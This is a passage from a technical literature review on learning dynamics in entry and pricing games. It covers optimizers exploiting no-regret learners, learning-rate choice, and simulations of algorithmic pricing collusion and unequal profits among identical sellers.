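Sorting can take much longer than the adjustment of the market as a whole. *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting* (2015) describes the usual pattern in large entry games, where the average number of entrants quickly approaches capacity but individual firms settle into fixed roles only in the long run. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) defines "aggregate learning" by the expected number of entrants alone. A researcher who tracked only the number of entrants could conclude that the market had converged before it was settled which firms would make the money.

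People sort too, but less predictably. Duffy and Hopkins had groups play the same entry game for 100 periods. Groups that were told only their own payoffs began to approach a sorted equilibrium near the end, and also telling them the total number of entrants hardly helped them sort. Groups that also saw each individual's choice sorted much sooner, although neither of the study's learning models uses that information.

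The equal equilibrium is also unstable under learning rules other than the gradient rule. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) studied "follow the regularized leader", a large family of no-regret algorithms that favour actions with high past payoffs without committing entirely to one. They proved that an equilibrium can be stable and attract these learners only if it is strict, meaning that any player who changed strategy alone would earn less. An equilibrium in which players randomise is never strict, because a player randomises only between actions that earn it the same. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) extended this result to players with noisy information and to players who see only their own payoffs. They also proved the converse, that strict equilibria attract the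 learners with probability as close to 1 as desired.

Learners that respond weakly to profit can keep behaving alike, however. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that when payoffs are small, so that players have little reason to prefer one action, both end up randomising. In the entry game, suppose each firm averages what entering would have earned so far, and each extra unit of that average multiplies its odds of entering by a fixed factor. If the factor is below about 4, both firms settle at the same probability of entry, between 0.5 and 0.58. If it is higher, their probabilities diverge. Firms may therefore earn equal profits while their algorithms explore heavily, then unequal profits once exploration fades.

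### Which markets divide identical firms

With two actions, the gap between identical gradient learners grows if each firm gains less from an action the more its rival takes it. For the firms to end up apart, the better action must also depend on what the rival does. Duffy and Hopkins give entering a market, going to a bar and driving on a road as examples of activities that become less attractive as more people take part. A fixed cost of doing business has the same effect if one firm's sales would cover it but each firm's share wouldn't when two firms split the sales.

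In the two-price market from the background section, by contrast, let x and y be the probabilities of charging 1.93. The slope of the first firm's profit is then −0.1049 + 0.0745y. This is negative for every y, so both firms move toward 1.47, and the gap between x and y shrinks at a rate of 0.0745 times its size. In the two-firm Cournot market, where x and y are outputs, the slope is 90 − 2x − y. A firm there wants to produce less when its rival produces more, but the gap still shrinks because a firm's own output affects the slope twice as much as its rival's does.

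Identical learners can also end up with unequal earnings when they have memory. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed a game with the same structure as the two-price market. Cooperating corresponds to charging the high price and defecting to undercutting. Each player cooperates with one probability after the other has cooperated and with another after the other has defected, and slowly adjusts both probabilities to raise its own payoff.

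In this game, T is the payoff for undercutting a high-price rival, R is the payoff when both prices are high, P is the payoff when both are low, and S is the payoff for charging the high price against a low-price rival. Fujimoto and Kaneko found that lasting inequality is possible only when undercutting gains more against a high-price rival than against a low-price one (T − R > P − S). The better-off player often earns more than R, while the other still earns more than P. The worse-off player therefore has no reason to return to both charging low prices, and it has already optimised its own strategy.

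Which player wins can depend on the starting point in a complicated way. In one set of runs with T = 5, R = 3.25, P = 1 and S = 0, the first player started with a 0.9 chance of cooperating after cooperation and a 0.1 chance after defection. The second also started at 0.9 after cooperation, and the runs differed only in its initial chance of cooperating after defection:

| Second player's initial chance of forgiving a defection | Final outcome |
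| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Both cooperate |
| 0.25 | First player earns more |
| 0.65 | Both cooperate |
| 0.70 | Second player earns more |

At 0.25 the second player becomes too forgiving. It keeps cooperating after the first player starts to defect, which makes defecting even more profitable. At 0.70 the first player exploits the second for a while, but the second then punishes so heavily that the first gives way. An observer who saw only the final profits would struggle to work out why one player had won.

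In the two-price market, T − R is 0.0304 and P − S is 0.1049, so this mechanism wouldn't produce lasting inequality there. The sessions in which Calvano and colleagues' identical sellers settled at unequal prices need another explanation. Fujimoto and Kaneko's players also evaluate their actions exactly. Their unequal outcomes form a continuous range, and nothing holds the players at any one point in it, so random exploration might make real learners drift along it.

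### A rival that plans ahead

So far both firms have adapted to current conditions. A firm that knows its rival is learning can instead choose its actions partly to influence what the rival learns. Computer scientists call this firm the optimizer and its rival the learner.

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn by committing in advance to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and letting the other player choose its best response. In the entry game this value is 2, because the rival's best response to a firm committed to entering every time is to stay out. In the two-price market it is 0.2229, the same as the Nash profit, because the rival's best response is to charge 1.47 whatever strategy the optimizer commits to.

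Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the game. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, slightly adjusted to break ties, and the learner finds the best response without the strategy being announced. A firm facing a no-regret learner in the entry game can thus take the market by always entering, and this unequal outcome doesn't depend on luck.

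In some games the optimizer can do even better by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, with the optimizer's payoff listed first. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
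| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it announces that it will play Bottom at most half the time, it earns no more than 0 on average, whichever column the learner chooses. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

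Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The learner's running totals for the three actions are then:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

During the first phase, the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing, while Mid builds up a large deficit. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds. Mid would now be the learner's best reply, earning 1 each round, but making up its deficit takes the whole second phase. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of them. The optimizer's average over the game is about 0.9, which approaches 1 as the small payoff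 in the table shrinks.

The learner ends with no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. The same strategy provably works against every mean-based algorithm, a class that includes Exp3 and multiplicative weights, another standard method that favours actions with higher past payoffs. Deng and colleagues built on work by Braverman, Mao and colleagues, who had shown that a seller can design auctions to extract extra revenue from a buyer that bids with a mean-based algorithm.

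### Learners that resist

A learner with no swap regret, the stricter standard from the previous section, avoids this outcome. In the example, the learner played Right in about 450 rounds, and the optimizer played Bottom in all of them. Playing Mid instead of Right in those rounds would have gained the learner 450, so its swap regret is high.

Deng and colleagues proved that no optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round, in the long run, from a learner with no swap regret. They grouped the rounds by the learner's action. For example, in the rounds when the learner played Right, the optimizer played Top and Bottom in some proportion. If Right were a poor response to that mixture, the learner would have swap regret, so Right must be close to a best response. The optimizer could then just as well have announced the mixture in advance, so its average profit in those rounds can't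 exceed the Stackelberg value. The same is true for every other group.

Ordinary no-regret learners are equally safe in two kinds of game. If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, the learner's no-regret guarantee limits how much the optimizer can take. If the learner has only two actions, no regret already implies no swap regret. The two-phase trick therefore requires the learner to have at least three actions, as it does in almost any realistic pricing problem.

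A learner with no swap regret is safe only in the sense that the optimizer gets no more than the Stackelberg value. In the entry game, such a learner still ends up outside the market and earns 0, while its rival earns 2.

A second learner can leave the optimizer worse off. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example with two learners that each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The optimizer earns 1 from the first outcome and 0 from the second. The learners can settle on the second without either having any regret, in which case the optimizer gets 0 instead of its Stackelberg value of 1. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for the optimizer, based on the worst outcome that no-regret learners might jointly reach.

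### How hard exploitation is to compute

Finding the best plan against a learner is much harder than finding a good one in a small example. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studied a learner that always picks the action with the highest total reward so far. It proved that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimizer's highest possible reward. But the proof relied on the difficulty of distinguishing a total reward of T from one of T − 1, where T is the number of rounds, so it left open whether an efficient algorithm could come close enough to make the loss per round negligible.

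Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient optimizer facing a learner from a broad class of mean-based learners can guarantee a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best sequence of actions would earn. This holds even if the optimizer is designed for one known learner, and even if it may randomise while the sequence it is compared with may not. An earlier result by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman covered only multiplicative weights and optimizers that don't randomise.

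Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof turns a well-known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. For each point, the optimizer can spend some rounds raising the learner's total for a rewarding action, then collect the reward while that total falls. If the optimizer has already done this for a directly connected point, the learner prefers an "alarm" action that pays the optimizer nothing. Planning the most profitable sequence therefore requires finding a large set of unconnected points.

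This gives little protection to a learner in a simple market. The theorem concerns the worst case in games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and an optimizer may still find a profitable plan that isn't the best one. The two-phase plan above requires no computation. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that playing the best response to the learner's current strategy each round is nearly optimal. The optimizer's total payoff falls short of the best possible by no more than the learner's regret bound.

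In practice, the greater difficulty may be knowing which algorithm the learner uses. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers an optimizer that receives advice about the learner's algorithm. The advice matters because the Stackelberg strategy is the best choice against a learner with no swap regret but may not be the best against an ordinary no-regret learner.

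### Choosing how fast to learn

A firm can also influence its rival without planning individual prices, through the learning rate it gives its algorithm. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, model two firms that each choose a learning rate once and then let gradient learning run. Their main example has these profits, with the firm's first:

| | Rival charges high price | Rival charges low price |
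| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm charges high price | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Firm charges low price | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

The low price is always the better choice, so learning ends there whatever the rates are. What the rates affect is how much each firm earns on the way. If x and y are the probabilities that the firms charge the high price, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their learning rates, then until a probability reaches zero

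rate of change of x = −(γ₁/2) × (2 − y)

rate of change of y = −(γ₂/2) × (2 − x)

The term 2 − y is the first firm's gain from charging the low price instead of the high one. It is 1 against a rival that always charges the high price (9 instead of 8) and 2 against one that always charges the low price (−1 instead of −3). In the notation used earlier, the general form of this term is

(P − S) + [(T − R) − (P − S)] × y

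The sign of the square bracket determines whether a firm should want a fast algorithm. If it is positive, undercutting gains more against a high-price rival. When the first firm learns faster, x falls sooner, which weakens the second firm's incentive to cut its price. The faster firm therefore moves to the low price earlier and faces a high-price rival for longer. Both effects raise its profit, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that faster is always better in this case. Both firms choose the maximum learning rate if there is one. Without a maximum, no equilibrium exists, because each firm would always want to learn faster.

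In the example the bracket is −1. A firm that learns faster still reaches the low price earlier, but it now strengthens its rival's incentive to follow, and the period of high prices ends sooner. With both firms starting at a 0.9 probability of the high price, a discount rate of 1 and the rival's learning rate fixed at 1, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that a firm's best learning rate is about 0.908. When both firms choose their rates, there is an equilibrium with both at about 0.479.

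Solving the equations for several pairs of rates shows how much the rates affect profits. The profits below are discounted averages, on a scale where permanently high prices would give each firm 8 and permanently low prices would give each −1.

| First firm's rate | Second firm's rate | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.908 | 1 | 2.518 | 2.740 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.517 | 2.517 |
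| 3 | 1 | 2.36 | 0.35 |
| Immediate switch to the low price | 1 | 2.07 | −1.61 |
| 0.479 | 0.479 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

A firm that learns three times as fast as its rival earns far more than the rival, but less than it would if it learned at the rival's speed. Out-earning a rival and maximising profit are therefore different goals, and a contest that ranked the two algorithms by profit would favour the faster one even though its owner would earn more with a slower one.

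In the table, slowing from 1 to 0.908 raises the firm's own profit by less than 0.1 percent. A firm tuning its algorithm by trial and error would be unlikely to notice so small a gain amid the ordinary noise in its profits. Most of the benefit comes when both firms slow down. If each slows to 0.479, prices take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low level instead of 1.2, and each firm's profit rises by 70 percent.

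Slow learning isn't an equilibrium in every market where the bracket is negative. The proof also requires T − P, the profit a low-price firm loses when its rival cuts its price, to be large enough compared with P − S, and it covers only certain starting probabilities. Where the equilibrium exists, the learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so firms that care more about the future choose slower algorithms.

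The algorithms in this model are given the exact slope of their profits, so they don't need to explore. A real pricing algorithm has to estimate that slope from its own sales. A low learning rate may help it average out noise, but may also make it too slow to keep up when demand changes. Simulations with learners of different speeds, discussed later, include some of these complications.

### High prices without threats

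The planning firm can gain without the learner losing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a market like the no-cost example in the previous section, where buyers pay up to 1 and go to the cheaper seller. One seller runs a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, chooses its pricing knowing that it faces this algorithm.

The proof begins with an optimizer that draws a price between 0 and 1 at random every round and ignores what its rival does. A learner that charges p against it makes the sale with probability about 1 − p and so earns p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 0.5. Since the learner has no regret, it must charge close to 0.5 in nearly all rounds. The optimizer then makes the sale whenever its random price is below 0.5 and earns about 0.125 per round, while the learner earns 0.25. Even this simple strategy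 keeps the average price at 0.375, whereas the competitive price is close to zero.

Any optimizer that does at least as well as random pricing must therefore earn some average amount c per round that doesn't shrink as the list of available prices gets finer. To do so, it has to charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least c²/8, which is half of c/2 × c/2 to allow for ties. Because the learner has no regret, it must earn at least about that much. So both sellers profit from high prices, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

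The formal proof guarantees only tiny amounts. The optimizer gets at least 0.0096 per round, which guarantees the learner only about 0.00001. To find more realistic figures, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimizer's best fixed distribution of prices for lists of up to 200 prices. In every case, each seller earned about 0.37 and buyers paid about 0.74 on average, roughly three-quarters of the monopoly price.

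The equal split comes from the shape of that distribution, which is essentially the one in the previous section's example of high prices without regret. The learner earns about 0.37 per round from any price between 0.37 and 1, so a slight adjustment by the optimizer makes it settle just below the maximum price of 1. The learner then sells in about 37 percent of rounds at a price near 1. The optimizer sells in the other 63 percent at an average price of about 0.58, which also comes to 0.37 per round. Under random pricing, the learner earns twice as much as the optimizer, so an optimizer that plans against a learner doesn't always earn more than the learner.

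If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by changing its algorithm. The optimizer already gets its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can earn against such a learner. The learner faces a fixed distribution of prices, so it can do no better than to find the most profitable price and keep charging it.

Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. On that view, high prices without such a scheme result from a failure to optimize. Here neither seller fails to optimize, and the optimizer can't punish its rival because its prices don't depend on what the rival does. A rule against algorithms that threaten competitors would not apply to this arrangement.

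The result depends on some favourable assumptions: there are only two sellers, each observes the other's full distribution of prices, and buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to 1. A version of the proof covers buyers who don't always choose the cheaper seller, provided they are sensitive enough to price. The result also depends on the optimizer not using a mean-based no-regret algorithm like its rival's. If it did, both sellers would eventually charge competitive prices and lose nearly all of their profit.

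## Pricing simulations with identical learners

When every seller has the same algorithm, costs and information, only chance or an artifact of the simulator can cause a lasting gap in profit. In one of the earliest simulations of such a market, identical sellers earned unequal profits, and their policies never fully converged.

### Two pricebots

Around 2000, researchers at IBM studied "pricebots", programs that reset an online seller's prices automatically. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, describe a market in which sellers offer the same product, such as a particular book, and production costs nothing. The most that a buyer will pay is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When there are two sellers, a quarter of buyers look at only one of them, picked at random, and the rest compare both and choose the cheaper. The cheaper seller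 therefore reaches 87.5 percent of buyers and the dearer one 12.5 percent. At a price of p, a fraction 1 − p of these buyers will buy, so profits per buyer in the market are

cheaper seller: 0.875 × p(1 − p)

dearer seller: 0.125 × p(1 − p)

If both sellers charged the monopoly price of 0.5, each would earn 0.125.

Sellers that always pick whichever price is most profitable at the moment get into endless price wars in this simulation. They undercut each other until the price reaches 0.037. A seller then earns more by charging 0.5 to the few buyers who don't compare prices, so it raises its price and the undercutting starts again. Each seller earns an average of 0.0892.

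A Q-learner facing such a seller learns to end the price war early. Once the rival's price falls below 0.196, the Q-learner cuts its own price straight to 0.037, and the rival responds by raising its price to 0.5. The Q-learner then averages 0.1089 and its rival 0.1076.

In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, Kephart and Tesauro (2000) found that two Q-learning sellers typically reached the same policy, similar to the one just described, when they gave little weight to future profit. When they gave it moderate or heavy weight, they approached a lopsided pair of policies that gave one seller a clear advantage. Tesauro and Kephart (2002) reported in *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that the starting conditions also mattered.

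In an unequal example with δ = 0.5, one seller ends each price war early with a sharp cut, and the other responds by returning to 0.5. The price never falls below 0.44. A short-sighted seller facing a price of 0.44 would undercut it and earn about 0.21, instead of the 0.03 it would earn by returning to 0.5. But over the whole cycle, the seller that returns to 0.5 averages 0.1171, more than the 0.0892 of the short-sighted pair. The seller that makes the sharp cut averages 0.1254, 7 percent more than its rival and slightly more than half of the monopoly profit.

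The learners never fully settle into this lopsided outcome. The Bellman error of a cell in the Q-table is the gap between its current estimate and the value the next update moves it toward. If all the errors are zero, further updates change nothing. Kephart and Tesauro found that the errors reach zero in the symmetric solution, but in the lopsided one they become small without ever vanishing. They called this pseudo-convergence, because the two sellers' policies keep oscillating slightly around a pair of policies that is never quite reached. A test based on average profits would probably count such a run as converged, but the stricter test of Calvano and colleagues would reject it for as long as the oscillations kept changing which price had the highest estimated value in even one state.

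The two profit figures come from a single pair of trained sellers. They show that identical learners can earn unequal profits, but not how often this happens or how large the gap usually is.

### The standard design

Most later simulations copy the market of Calvano and colleagues. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the share of buyers who choose the seller is

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1 ]

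The 1 stands for the option of buying neither product. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers; the smaller it is, the more buyers would switch over a small difference in price. Both sellers choose simultaneously from 15 prices, which run from just below the Nash price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93. In period t, each seller explores, meaning it picks a price at random, with probability e^(−βt). If β is 0.00001, this probability is still 37 percent after 100,000 periods but less than 1 percent after 500,000.

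After training, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price. The rival cut its own price in response, and both sellers then gradually returned to the earlier level. With three or four sellers, prices were closer to the Nash level but still well above it. The design leaves out a good deal, including changes in demand and the entry of new firms, but its simplicity has made it easy for other researchers to change one feature at a time.

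### A faster algorithm with more varied results

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, by Kevin Michael Frick, keeps this market but replaces Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a method that trains two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates how much each price is worth. The actor turns last period's prices into a bell-shaped distribution, from which the seller draws its next price. The seller can charge any price in the range, and each experience also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The training objective rewards some randomness as well as profit, so the seller never stops exploring entirely.

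Frick ran 100 seeds for 50,000 periods each, or about six years at one price change an hour. Profits fell toward the Nash level and then rose, varying widely between runs. By the end, the profit index ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 and averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.85 for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. About one run in ten exceeded 0.5. Frick puts the index for sellers that price at random at about 0.4, which is above this average, so an index well above zero is not enough to show that sellers have learned to coordinate.

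To test whether punishments supported the high prices, Frick froze the policies, removed their randomness and let the sellers play for 50 periods. Frick then made one seller charge its best response to the rival's last price for one period, before both returned to their learned policies. Frick repeated this for each seller in each run. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests, with a margin of error from 30 to 43 percent. This is a share of tests, not of simulations as the paper's abstract says, and within a run the cut might be profitable for one seller but not the other.

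Passing this test is only limited evidence that sellers punish price cuts. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41 percent of cuts already failed to raise the seller's profit. Near the Nash price, a best response barely changes a seller's profit, so it can be unattractive even without punishment. The share of failed cuts fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods, then rose again as some sellers learned to punish. Runs that passed the test tended to have higher profits, but the correlation was only 0.20.

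When a price cut raised a seller's profit, the gain was usually tiny. At the end of training, three-quarters of all the tested cuts gained less than 0.02 percent over 100 periods, which a seller learning from its own profits would struggle to notice. Many of these sellers therefore kept their prices high even though a cut would not have been effectively punished, but they lost little profit by doing so.

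When the price cut was unprofitable, the rival typically responded by charging low prices for one period. The sellers then matched each other's prices and raised them step by step. In a run that Frick examined in detail, prices could settle at two levels, one high and one close to the Nash price. With both policies frozen, the sellers returned to the high price after a small cut but settled at the low one after a large cut.

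Adding sellers made high prices harder to sustain. With three sellers, the average index fell to about 0.25 and the price cut was unprofitable in 30 percent of cases. With four, punishments made a sizable share of cuts unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

### Spontaneous coupling

Sellers can also keep prices high when they cannot punish each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) attributes this to spontaneous coupling, a link between the sellers' estimates. The sellers explore independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

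One of their examples has two sellers with no costs and no memory. Each can charge either 0.5 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. A seller therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever its rival charges.

Suppose both sellers start by charging 2 and care only about current profit. Each occasionally tests the low price and earns 1.25, so its estimate for that price rises until it passes 1 and the seller switches. Its rival then earns nothing and soon switches too. In the simplest case, both switch together when their estimates are 1.02 for the low price and 1.00 for the high one. Both then earn 0.625, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for the low price drops to 0.98. The estimate for the high price is still 1.00 because neither seller has charged it while the other was charging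 the low price. Both sellers therefore return to 2, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle depends on each seller updating only the estimate for the price it charged. If a seller also worked out what the other price would have earned, it would see that charging 2 against a low-price rival earns nothing. Its estimate for the high price would drop to 0.90, below the 0.98 for the low price, and it would have no reason to return to the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners which update all their estimates at the same speed learn to play an action that is always best, if there is one. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) had earlier found in simulations that updating every price led to competitive pricing when sellers gave no weight to the future, while updating only the price charged led to markedly different prices.

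Frequent exploration can also break the cycle. Banchio and Mantegazza work out how much is needed in a game where two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they contributed. Keeping the money is always better for a player, but both gain if both contribute. When two Q-learners start with the same estimates, the cooperative cycle can survive only if the exploration probability is below

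1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Above a threshold exploration probability, the learners always end up keeping their money. Below it, the result depends on their initial estimates. The threshold is 0.18 for g = 1.2 and 0.67 for g = 1.8, both above the 0.1 or less that researchers typically use. If the learners start with different estimates, the equations can be chaotic, but in simulations the learners still cooperate about as often as the formula for equal initial estimates predicts.

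Xu and Zhao (2024) find that memoryless sellers who keep exploring a little will spend nearly all their time at the Nash price. This is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's result because their equations describe sellers that learn in very small steps over a fixed stretch of time, so that luck averages out. Over an unlimited time, rare runs of bad luck can still break the cycle. Xu and Zhao therefore attribute such high prices to insufficient learning. The distinction may matter little to a firm or its customers if the high prices last for years.

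Coupling makes identical sellers behave alike, so it helps explain why their profits are high but not why they would be unequal. In the entry game described earlier, by contrast, identical learners come to behave differently.

### Sellers that change prices at different times

In the coupling example, both sellers go back to the high price in the same period. If only one did, it would earn nothing, its estimate for the high price would fall to 0.90, and it would return to the low price. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tests how much this timing matters. Each of its two Q-learners revises its price at random moments. Whenever one revises, the other does so at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 they always revise together, as in the standard design, and at q = 0 their timing is independent.

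Without memory, the sellers needed synchrony to keep prices high. Across 100 runs for each combination of q and the exploration rate, the profit index fell as q fell, and at q = 0 it was close to the competitive level. At very high exploration rates the index rose again, but only because sellers that choose at random charge high prices more often.

Conjeaud and colleagues also changed the timing of updates partway through a run. Two memoryless sellers, each choosing between two prices, first made 100,000 simultaneous updates, alternating between phases of high and low prices. After the switch to independent timing, their estimates fell steadily and they ended up charging the low price most of the time. This is good evidence for the coupling explanation, since nothing else about the market had changed.

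For sellers with memory, the result depended on what they observed. If each could see its rival's current price, profits stayed high and punishments appeared even at q = 0. If each saw only the rival's average price since its own last update, the index at low q was barely above that of sellers playing at random, and hardly any punishments appeared. To detect punishments, Conjeaud and colleagues forced price cuts on trained and untrained sellers, then checked whether a clustering program could separate the two sets of reactions without labels.

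These experiments with memory used only 10 runs for each value of q. An outcome with a 10 percent chance of occurring in each run would be absent from all 10 about 35 percent of the time. The broad pattern probably holds, but rarer outcomes could easily have failed to appear.

Sellers in an auction usually act at the same moment, whereas online shops change prices at different times, as their stock or demand changes. Coupling among memoryless sellers is therefore a less worrying explanation for high retail prices than the standard simulations suggest. This conclusion does not apply to shops that can read each other's current prices.

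### Firms that split into groups

Identical learners may settle into different kinds of business when there are more sellers and more ways to compete. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) simulated an economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 firms that make machinery and 100 firms that make consumer goods. They replaced between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with Q-learners, while the rest followed rules of thumb.

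Each learner observes how its price compares with the market average and how its output compares with demand. It then chooses how much to change its price and its output. Its reward is its profit, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. Consumers visit a few firms at random and buy from the cheapest first, so competition is tougher when they visit more firms.

When consumers visited two firms, a single learner sold very little at very high prices. When they visited five, it undercut the market and sold a lot, a strategy Brusatin and colleagues call dumping. A third strategy, moderate sales at roughly the market price, appeared when there were more learners.

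Brusatin and colleagues then compared two ways of training several learners, with consumers visiting five firms. When all the learners shared one Q-table, three or more of them settled on the market price. When each had its own table, three learners all kept dumping. With four or more learners, some dumped and others charged the market price, and with 15 or more, a third group sold small amounts at high prices. All the learners started with empty tables, the same reward and the same choices, and could not communicate.

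The learners with separate tables earned more in total. Brusatin and colleagues attribute this to the division into groups, since some firms can keep using a strategy that wouldn't work if every firm adopted it. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because three learners earned far more with separate tables than with a shared one, even though all three were still dumping.

Brusatin and colleagues show each learner's price and sales but combine the learners' profits, so it isn't clear whether one group earned more than another. Firms with very different strategies can still earn similar amounts. The study's averages also come from 20 test simulations with firms that were already trained, so they don't show whether training again would produce the same groups.

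### What average profits hide

Averages can hide differences between runs as well as between sellers. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) ran 1,000 simulations of a market in which two identical Q-learners take turns changing their prices. There are seven possible prices from 0 to 1, production is free and the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Each seller earns 0.125 at the monopoly price of 0.5, compared with a competitive benchmark of about 0.061. Siegieda then used a clustering program to group the runs by final prices.

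| How the run ended | Share of runs | Average profit per seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both at 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Repeated undercutting and price jumps | 29.5% | 0.094 |
| Both at 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both at 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |

The average profit over all runs is 0.109, almost exactly what sellers earn when both charge 1/3, even though more than half of the runs did not settle at that price. Siegieda notes that profits were unequal only in the runs with repeated undercutting, but reports just the average profit for those runs.

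Averaging can also hide a profit gap between sellers in the same run, as in the two-price example earlier, even when the profit index is high. Suppose that one seller in the market of Calvano and colleagues settles on a price of 1.75 and the other on 1.85. The demand formula gives profits of 0.368 and 0.280, so the seller with the lower price earns 32 percent more. The profit index is 0.88, close to the 0.86 that Calvano and colleagues report for sessions with constant but unequal prices.

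Separate averages for each seller can still hide a gap between them if the averages are taken over many runs. When the sellers are identical, the labels "firm 1" and "firm 2" are arbitrary. If each firm does better in half of the runs, their averages will be nearly the same, however large the gap is in every run. In Siegieda's undercutting runs, for example, firm 1's average price was 0.469 and firm 2's was 0.460, but the lower of the two prices in each period averaged 0.302 and the higher one 0.627. These figures don't show whether the same firm was usually the cheaper one.

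A study of unequal outcomes should report each agent's profit in each run, measured over the same final stretch of time. It should calculate the gap between the highest and lowest profits within each run before averaging across runs. Showing the full distribution of gaps is worthwhile, since a moderate average could come from many small gaps or a few very large ones. The study should also state the number of seeds and how often each agent earned the most.

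The studies of identical price-setters report profits as follows.

| Study | Repetitions | Profits reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kephart and colleagues | One pair of learned policies | Each seller separately |
| Calvano and colleagues | 1,000 sessions | Average of both sellers, with the share of sessions ending at unequal prices |
| Brusatin and colleagues | 20 test simulations per setting | Learners combined, with each one's price and sales |
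| *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* | 100 seeds | Average of the sellers in each run, with the spread across runs |
| Conjeaud and colleagues | 100 runs per setting without memory, 10 with it | Average of both sellers |
| Siegieda | 1,000 runs | Average of both sellers for each type of ending |

Only the oldest study in the table reports separate profits for two identical learners, and only for one pair. The later studies have enough runs to measure how often profits differ and by how much, but their main results are averages that hide these differences. They mainly examined whether prices would be high, and the average is a reasonable measure for that. There is therefore much less evidence on unequal profits among identical price-setters than the number of simulations would suggest.

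## Pricing simulations with learners that differ

Real competitors are unlikely to have the same software, settings and costs. When sellers differ, a profit gap need not come from chance, but it can be hard to tell which difference caused it. The seller that earns more may have the better algorithm, or it may just face a rival that can't respond.

### Faster and slower Q-learners

The smallest change is to give two tabular Q-learners different learning rates. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried six pairings of rates between 0.01 and 0.5, with 20 runs of each. The faster learner generally charged less, sold more and earned more than the slower one. These differences were clearest when the rates were far apart, such as 0.5 and 0.01, and shrank as the rates came closer.

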